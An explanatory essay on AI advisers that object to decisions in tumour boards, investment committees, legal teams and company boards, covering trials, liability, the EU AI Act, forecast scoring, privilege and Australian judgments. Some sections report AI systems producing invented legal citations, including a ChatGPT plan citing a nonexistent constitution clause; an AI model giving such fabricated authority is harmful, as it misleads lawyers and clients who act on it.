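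A liver cancer trial in Berlin, designed to randomise 1,200 patients, can't show whether a decision algorithm improves decisions or survival. Ng, Oehring and colleagues (2023) explain in *Concordance of a decision algorithm and multidisciplinary team meetings* that every patient has an ordinary board meeting, and that the algorithm runs afterwards without affecting treatment. The main target is agreement, with a kappa of at least 0.75. The trial's most useful feature for testing dissent is a separate reference board, which decides whose recommendation better fits the evidence when the algorithm and the first board disagree.

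The closest evidence on patients' health comes from a Danish study, described by Nikitaras and colleagues, that used a model outside tumour board meetings. The model estimated the risk of death after bowel cancer surgery, and patients at higher risk received more intensive preparation and care. Severe complications occurred in 19.1% of these patients, compared with 28.0% of those who had standard care. The study was not randomised, and it tested the model and the care programme together. It does not establish that an AI adviser on a tumour board makes patients live longer or suffer less.

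### One patient from referral to record

An invented case shows how the safeguards could work together. A surgeon has removed a 76-year-old woman's colon cancer, which had spread to nearby lymph nodes, and asks the board which chemotherapy she should have. The referral lists "diabetes, well controlled". The main options are capecitabine alone or capecitabine with oxaliplatin, which can cause lasting numbness in the hands and feet. The board has agreed in advance to count a choice as wrong if most members of an outside specialist panel would reject it after reading the whole file. It has set the objection threshold at 0.24.

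The adviser reads the original documents the day before the meeting and saves a blind answer, before seeing any member's opinion. In *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, an AI also answered the day before the board met, for 64 blood cancer patients, and the board did not see its answers. In this section's case, the adviser finds a letter from the diabetes clinic that records numbness in both feet. It recommends capecitabine alone and estimates a 35% chance that adding oxaliplatin would be wrong.

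Members can't write private notes on 43 patients, so the coordinator requests them only for the few cases where the adviser has the most doubt and for some others chosen at random, so that a request doesn't reveal the adviser's concern. Four of the six members favour adding oxaliplatin. The adviser's doubt is above the threshold, so it speaks before the discussion: "I disagree with adding oxaliplatin, and I think there is a 35% chance that it is the wrong choice. The diabetes clinic found numbness in both feet, which the referral doesn't mention. Has anyone examined her for nerve damage?"

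The oncologist examined the patient last week and found that the numbness was mild and had not reached her hands. The cancer was in seven lymph nodes, so the oncologist thinks the risk of relapse justifies the stronger treatment. The specialist nurse adds that the patient sews for a living. The adviser lowers its estimate to 27% because of the examination, which still leaves it above the threshold. But the board has answered the objection, so the adviser doesn't repeat it.

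**The record.** The coordinator enters the following in the minutes.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Adviser's blind answer | Capecitabine alone; 35% chance that adding oxaliplatin is wrong |
| Leading option | Capecitabine with oxaliplatin |
| Objection | Numbness in both feet, recorded by the diabetes clinic but not in the referral |
| Reply | Oncologist: numbness mild, hands unaffected, high risk of relapse |
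| Adviser's revised estimate | 27%, because of the oncologist's examination |
| Recommendation | Offer the combination; check for nerve damage before each dose and stop oxaliplatin if it worsens |
| To discuss with the patient | The risk of lasting numbness, given her work |
| Review | Outcome and panel's verdict in 12 months |

The board overrode the objection but, because of it, added the nerve checks and a question for the patient. A count of changed treatments would include neither addition.

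If an objection and its reply take a minute and a half, and the adviser objects in a fifth of cases, a meeting with 43 patients will run about 13 minutes longer. A board that can't spare the time could take routine cases without discussion or raise the adviser's threshold for objecting. It could also hear the adviser only after deciding, as the Mainz board did, despite the drawback of objecting that late.

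### Who is responsible for an overridden objection

Suppose the patient develops lasting numbness and can no longer sew, and the outside panel concludes that oxaliplatin was the wrong choice. In that case, the board overrode a correct objection. The adviser can't be held legally responsible, so a claim would be against the clinicians, the hospital or the company that made the adviser.

The rules differ between countries, but courts generally ask whether clinicians took reasonable care given what they knew at the time. Rejecting advice that later proves correct is not negligent in itself. In the earlier example of 200 decisions, only 14 of the adviser's 41 objections were correct, so a reasonable board would often reject them. The oncologist here had examined the patient and given a reason, which is much easier to defend than ignoring the letter. Members can't assume the board as a whole will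 take the blame. Australian courts could hold each consultant involved responsible for decisions within their own expertise, but only 48% of doctors in the Australian survey believed they were individually liable.

Jurors may judge an override more harshly than this standard suggests. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked American adults to act as jurors judging a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The participants sided with the patient more often when an AI had detected the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too. Information about the AI's error rates tended to help the radiologist. The participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate, and a radiologist reading one scan differs from a board weighing several treatments. Still, a hospital should record its adviser's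 false objections, so that a court can see how often the board was right to override it.

Fear of being sued could also distort the board's decisions. Members might accept a doubtful objection because a written override looks legally risky, or they might leave objections out of the minutes. The hospital could reduce both risks by requiring the board to give a short reason whether it accepts or rejects an objection, so that overrides aren't the only decisions it has to defend.

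### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a particular concern for systems that recommend decisions. An adviser that recommends treatment for individual patients will probably count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale.

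The article supports a board's right to override an objection, but it doesn't settle who is liable if the override harms a patient. It focuses on people who rely on AI too much, not on those who dismiss a correct warning. Awareness of over-reliance is a limited safeguard, since the physicians in Pakistan who had trained in judging AI output still did worse when its advice contained errors. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A consultant chairing a tumour board has the authority, but may not have enough time for oversight with two and a half minutes per patient.

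The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these requirements to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as 2 August 2028, so a hospital should check which date is in force when it buys an adviser. Before the requirements apply, the hospital can still ask the supplier to show how board members will see the adviser's limits and override its advice.

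## Using a dissenting adviser in a legal team or an investment committee

An investment committee or a legal team usually has far more time for each decision than a tumour board, so its adviser can read and explain more. But it is harder to find out whether the adviser was right, because investments take years to pay off and most lawsuits settle before a judge decides them. A court may also order the committee to hand over what the adviser wrote.

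### GIC's virtual committee member

GIC, the fund that invests Singapore's reserves, demonstrated two such tools in July 2025, a Virtual Investment Committee and a chatbot called the "Agentic Devil's Advocate". Staff upload data and background material on a proposed investment. Bloomberg Law's *Sovereign Fund GIC Uses AI ‘Devil’s Advocate’ for Dealmaking* (2025) reports that they receive a detailed summary of the key issues and examples of questions to ask about an hour later.

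GIC (2025) described its virtual committee member as a prototype meant to ask probing questions, challenge assumptions and offer contrarian insights during discussions. The prototype draws on more than 40 years of investment data, according to GIC's *Report on the Management of the Government's Portfolio for the Year 2024/25*. Some of GIC's private investment teams were also using lists of AI-generated questions to test deals, a GIC strategist said in *How next-gen investors at GIC, Temasek harness AI potential* (2025).

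GIC has said little about the prototype since. The chief executive's letter in GIC's *Report on the Management of the Government’s Portfolio for the Year 2025/26* discusses AI as something to invest in but does not mention the virtual committee member. GIC does not appear to have published any figures on how often the tool changed a decision or whether those changes paid off.

Judging by GIC's description, the tool produces questions but no estimate of the chance that an investment will fail, so nobody can check its calibration. Its main advantage is probably its access to GIC's records of past deals, since few committee members will remember a similar deal from the 1990s. However, those records may reflect GIC's blind spots, and they can show how an investment turned out only if GIC made it.

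### AI in company boardrooms

Company boards have begun using AI to challenge their managers. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), a Fortune article, describes a director at a company that makes many acquisitions who asks an AI to argue against every deal. The chief executive of another company has an AI play an activist investor, a shareholder who campaigns for changes in how a company is run. The head of Diligent, which sells software to boards, told Birchall that this spares directors "awkward" arguments. But the dissent is assigned, so the board can't use it to tell which deals are bad.

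Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, and others have given an AI a formal position. The table lists examples from Birchall and from Bana and Julka (2026), in *The rise of AI board members*.

| System | Organisation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Vital (2014) | Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital fund | Votes on investments |
| Aiden Insight (2024) | International Holding Company, Abu Dhabi | Observer without a vote |
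| Alice Ing (2024) | Real Estate Institute of New South Wales | Adviser |
| SKAI (2025) | Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund | Voting member |

The fund's chief executive says SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. Kazakhstan's financial regulator says the appointment breaks national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. In most countries directors must be human, as Bana and Julka explain, so an adviser without a vote carries much less legal risk.

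There is hardly any evidence on whether these systems improve decisions. Bana and Julka credit Vital with helping to save its fund from collapse, but nobody knows how the fund would have done without it. They also describe an experiment at the Austrian company Giesswein, where AI in executive meetings led managers to consider more alternatives and slowed them down enough to think. It is unclear whether their decisions improved as a result. Members could also defer too much to the AI. In a study by the software company SAP, about 74% of executives reported more confidence in business advice from AI than in advice from colleagues or friends.

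### Why investment results are poor feedback

Investment results arrive late and depend heavily on luck. GIC judges itself mainly by its return above inflation over the previous 20 years. That return was 3.8% a year for the period ending in March 2025 and 3.4% for the period ending in March 2026. The two periods share 19 years, so the fall comes entirely from replacing the earliest year with the latest. GIC warns that even a 20-year return can depend on whether a market boom or crash falls near the start or end of the period.

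The results of single investments vary much more. Suppose a fund buys ten companies a year, and their annual returns, measured over five years, have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The adviser objects to two of the ten each year, and those companies return on average 5 points a year less than the others. Even if the committee ignored every objection and bought all ten, it would need about 440 purchases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take 44 years, plus five more to measure the returns on the last purchases.

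Rejected deals make the record misleading as well as short. Suppose the adviser objects to 40 deals, 20 of which would lose money. The committee recognises some of the correct objections and drops ten of the bad deals, but also four of the good ones. It buys the other 26, of which ten lose money. The adviser appears to have been right 38% of the time on the deals the committee bought, but it was right on 50% of all 40. Its apparent accuracy falls further as members get better at recognising correct objections.

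### Logging forecasts that can be scored

A committee can get faster feedback by breaking an objection into forecasts that events will soon settle. In the earlier example, the adviser gave a purchase a 40% chance of losing money because the company's two largest customers had contracts ending in March. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that at least one of them will leave. If one leaves, it puts the chance of a loss at 50%, and otherwise at 25%. The overall chance is then

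0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40

The committee won't know for years whether the purchase lost money, but it will know in April whether the customers are staying. Breaking the estimate down also shows how to update it. If one customer signs an extension and the chance of losing either customer falls to 40%, the chance that the purchase loses money falls to 35%.

Before the vote, the chair records the adviser's probability and the median of the members' private estimates for each forecast. Each forecast needs a deadline and a source that will settle it, such as the company's audited accounts. The log below is invented and uses Brier scores, the squared error described earlier, so lower is better.

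| Forecast | Adviser | Members | Happened? | Adviser's score | Members' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large customer leaves by 31 March | 60% | 20% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| The finance director leaves within a year | 15% | 10% | No | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Next year's revenue is below the memo's forecast | 55% | 35% | No | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| The company breaches a loan condition within two years | 20% | 10% | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |
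| Average | | | | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The adviser has the better average, but only because of the first forecast. Forecasts about one company also tend to succeed or fail together, so four of them are weaker evidence than four forecasts about different companies. Still, ten purchases a year would give the committee 40 forecasts, most of which would be settled within two years.

The log should include rejected deals. If the company is public, or another buyer reports on it, the committee can often find out whether the customer left or revenue fell short. The committee won't be able to check some forecasts because the information is private, and the chair should count those to show how incomplete the record is.

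An adviser can forecast accurately and still raise poor objections. An investment committee might agree that a company will probably lose a customer and still buy it, because the price already allows for the loss. The committee can use the log to see whether the adviser notices real risks, but it has to judge separately whether those risks should have changed the decision.

### Where dissent belongs in a legal team

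A legal team could use an AI adviser's objections when it first assesses a case, decides whether to settle, or reviews a contract. At the first assessment, the team often has only one side's account and few of the documents. An adviser that rereads the file as new documents arrive can point out when the team's early opinion no longer fits them.

In settlement decisions, an objection matters only if it changes which choice is better. Suppose a client is claiming $10 million, would spend another $800,000 to reach a verdict, and has an offer of $5 million. To keep the sum simple, assume that the client wins everything or nothing and that each side pays its own costs. Going to trial is worth more on average than the offer if the chance of winning is above

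(5 + 0.8) / 10 = 58%

If the team puts the chance of winning at 70%, a trial is worth $6.2 million on average. If the adviser puts it at 50%, a trial is worth $4.2 million and the client should consider settling. If the adviser puts it at 62%, the team can note the disagreement and keep its plan. The adviser should therefore calculate the break-even probability before deciding whether to speak. A client who can't afford to lose may sensibly settle even at 70%, and that choice belongs to the client.

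Contract risks are harder to score because most contracts never lead to a dispute. The team can at least check whether the adviser has read the clause correctly and whether the other side would accept a change. An objection to a standard clause that the client has signed for years without trouble may be correct but not worth the delay.

### What is known about legal predictions

Lawyers seem overconfident about their own cases. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers to set a minimum goal for a case and say how confident they were of reaching it. The lawyers fell short of their goals in 44% of cases and were overconfident overall, and those with more experience were no better calibrated. Asking some of them to think of reasons they might fail didn't improve their calibration. An adviser that only asks a team to imagine losing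 may not help either, so it should supply a fact or precedent the team has overlooked.

*Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) examined 2,054 cases in which the parties had turned down settlement offers. Plaintiffs ended up with a worse result than the offer in 61% of cases, and defendants in 24%. The defendants' mistakes cost them about $1.1 million on average, compared with $43,000 for plaintiffs. A team defending a claim may therefore want its adviser to object more readily when the team is about to reject an offer. These cases had all failed to settle, however, so they probably include more misjudged offers than a typical lawyer's caseload.

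Research on predicting court decisions offers limited help. In an early test, Ruger, Kim and colleagues (2004) found that a simple statistical model predicted 75% of the US Supreme Court's decisions in one term, compared with 59% for legal experts. A commercial dispute in a lower court is a different problem, partly because its facts may still be in doubt. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed more than 150 papers and concluded that only about 7% actually predicted court decisions. Many of the others used text from the judgments, which judges write after they know the result.

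Most cases also settle, so nobody learns what the court would have decided, just as nobody learns how a rejected investment would have done. A legal team can instead log forecasts about events earlier in the case, such as whether the judge will dismiss part of the claim or admit an expert's report. None of these studies tested whether an AI's objections lead a legal team to better settlements, so the argument for using a dissenting adviser in legal work rests on lawyers' known overconfidence and on experiments in other fields.

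### Invented citations

An AI adviser can raise a false objection based on a legal authority it has invented. Suppose it warns that a claim will fail under a precedent that doesn't exist, and the team advises the client to drop the claim. Opponents and judges often catch invented cases in court documents, but they don't see a team's internal advice, so the mistake may never come to light.

Court cases show how false citations get past lawyers. In *Murray v State of Victoria*, Murphy (2025) ordered an Australian law firm to pay the other parties' costs after it filed documents with false or incorrect citations. Mondaq's *Australian Federal Court orders costs against law firm* reports that a junior solicitor had relied on Google Scholar without checking the results, and the supervisor had not made sure that anyone reviewed the work. LawFuel's *Bell Gully Bought Harvey Firm-Wide* reports that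 New Zealand's Supreme Court identified apparently invented citations that used real case names, so a quick search for the name might have seemed to confirm them.

The adviser should therefore open every judgment it cites and attach the passage it relies on. A separate program can check that the case exists and that the quotation matches. The program won't catch a misreading of a real case, so a lawyer should read the passage and check that it supports the objection before the team acts.

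### Could the other side demand the objection?

In discovery, parties to a lawsuit obtain relevant documents from each other. Legal privilege lets a client withhold certain confidential communications. The rules vary by country, but in Australia privilege generally covers communications made mainly to obtain legal advice or to prepare for litigation.

An investment committee's objection will usually fall outside that protection, because the committee is making a business decision. If the purchase fails and investors sue, they could probably obtain a document that put the chance of a loss at 40%. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the Australian firm Clayton Utz, recommends treating AI chats, recordings and transcripts like emails, since a court or regulator may require them. It also warns that putting confidential material into an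 outside company's AI system could waive privilege. *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026), a lecture by the Chief Justice of New South Wales, notes that public tools such as ChatGPT may carry greater security risks than systems built for one company.

A legal team has a stronger claim to privilege if a lawyer asks the adviser for an objection in order to advise a client. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York refused to protect exchanges with Claude that a defendant had started without a lawyer's direction and later passed to counsel. Other courts may take a different view.

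Privilege that covers an objection doesn't extend to the facts behind it. If the adviser bases its doubt on a damaging email, the other side may still be entitled to the email. To give the objection the best chance of protection, a lawyer should request it on a confidential system, limit who receives it, and keep it separate from commercial advice. If one document discusses both the strength of a claim and the price of a deal, the parties may dispute whether its main purpose was legal or commercial.

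### What two Australian judgments mean for directors

In *ASIC v Bekier*, Australia's corporate regulator sued executives and directors of the casino company Star Entertainment over its handling of money-laundering and other risks. In March 2026, Justice Michael Lee found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had breached their duty of care. In June, the court imposed a A$700,000 penalty and a six-year disqualification on Bekier, and a A$400,000 penalty and a seven-year disqualification on Martin (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026, *ASIC v Bekier*).

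The court cleared the seven non-executive directors but did not endorse how they had governed the company. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, Lee (2026) wrote that all the directors, except in one limited respect, had failed to pursue lines of inquiry as rigorously as one might expect. An AI adviser could help such a board by raising questions the directors have not asked.

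It would also change what the directors know. Ashurst's *When Management Fails the Board* explains that the court refused to judge them on information they had never received, or on what they might have learned by asking more questions. Once an adviser has warned directors about a specific risk, they can no longer say that nobody told them. Some boards may decide against having an adviser for this reason, but the judgment also offers some protection to directors who answer a warning. Australia's "business judgment rule", which can protect directors whose decisions turn out badly, applies only if they consciously made a decision, and a reasoned reply to an objection is good evidence that they did.

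Lee also commented on directors' use of AI, though the outcome didn't depend on it. According to the court's summary, reprinted in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)*, technology can help directors understand information but "cannot displace human judgment". Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) reports that Lee wanted boards to adopt formal AI policies and warned that AI summaries don't replace careful reading. A director who reads only the adviser's objections would therefore be taking a serious legal risk.

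In *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, also reported as *In the matter of Lanmar Pty Ltd (No 2)*, an AI helped two directors do what they already wanted. Martin Drebber, Peter O'Connor and Drew Landes were the directors of a defence consultancy, and each controlled a third of the shares. Drebber and O'Connor were unhappy with Landes's work and asked ChatGPT what to do. It produced a plan that treated Landes as an employee and ended with Landes's removal from management, according to Cole and Cooper in *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*. Neely (2026), in *AI in the boardroom*, reports that the plan also cited a nonexistent clause of the company's constitution.

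Australasian Lawyer's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm* reports that Landes replied in writing that he was a director, not staff. The other two carried on, and over several months they shut him out of the finances, a major tender and meetings about the business. In July 2026, Justice Ashley Black found that it was oppressive to exclude Landes without giving his company a reasonable chance to take out its capital. The court appointed a receiver to sell all the shares in Lanmar, including those of Drebber and O'Connor. Black accepted that the two may have genuinely believed that Landes was underperforming, but wrote that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser".

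A dissenting adviser with access to the shareholder register could have pointed out that Landes was an owner. But Landes had already correctly made much the same objection, and the directors had stopped listening, so the adviser would not have protected them.

Neither court decided what a board must do when an AI objects. In both cases, the court relied heavily on what people had written at the time. Neely argues that directors' legal risk comes mainly from their records, whatever tool they use, but accepts that two cases are limited evidence.

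### How much of an objection to record

A committee can record the whole exchange or only its own reply. For the customer contracts, a full record would include the adviser's 40% estimate and the reason for it, the committee's reply that one customer had signed an extension, and the revised estimate of 35%. In a shorter record, the committee would write only that it had considered the risk of losing a large customer and noted the extension.

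The full record lets the committee score the adviser and shows that the directors answered a specific warning. Mondaq's *The art and science of company minutes* explains that courts look at minutes to see what questions directors asked and how far they tested management's recommendations. If the investment fails, though, an opponent can use the same record against the directors, especially if the committee hasn't kept the adviser's false objections too. Members may therefore give guarded replies, or avoid asking the adviser about the deals that worry them most.

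If the committee records only its reply to the adviser's objection, opponents in a lawsuit have less to quote and members may speak more freely. But nobody can then check the adviser's calibration, and a chair who favours the deal can describe a serious objection as a minor one. The objection may not stay private either, because the AI system may store its own copy. Deleting that copy once a lawsuit is likely could harm the committee more than the objection would.

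It seems best to record the adviser's objections in full and the members' discussion only in outline. The adviser has no reputation to protect, so a permanent record won't make it more cautious unless its designers train it to be. The minutes can give the committee's reasons without naming everyone who had doubts. The forecast log needs only the questions, probabilities, deadlines and outcomes.

The members' private notes are more sensitive, because they too could have to be disclosed in discovery. Members should know this before they write any. The committee can delete the wording of the notes on a set schedule and keep the numbers, as long as it stops deleting as soon as it expects a dispute. A legal team can keep the full exchange in the client's privileged file.

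None of the studies or judgments described here compared how these kinds of record affect candour. A fund with several committees could do so by randomly assigning each committee one kind of record, then comparing how many doubts members raise aloud.
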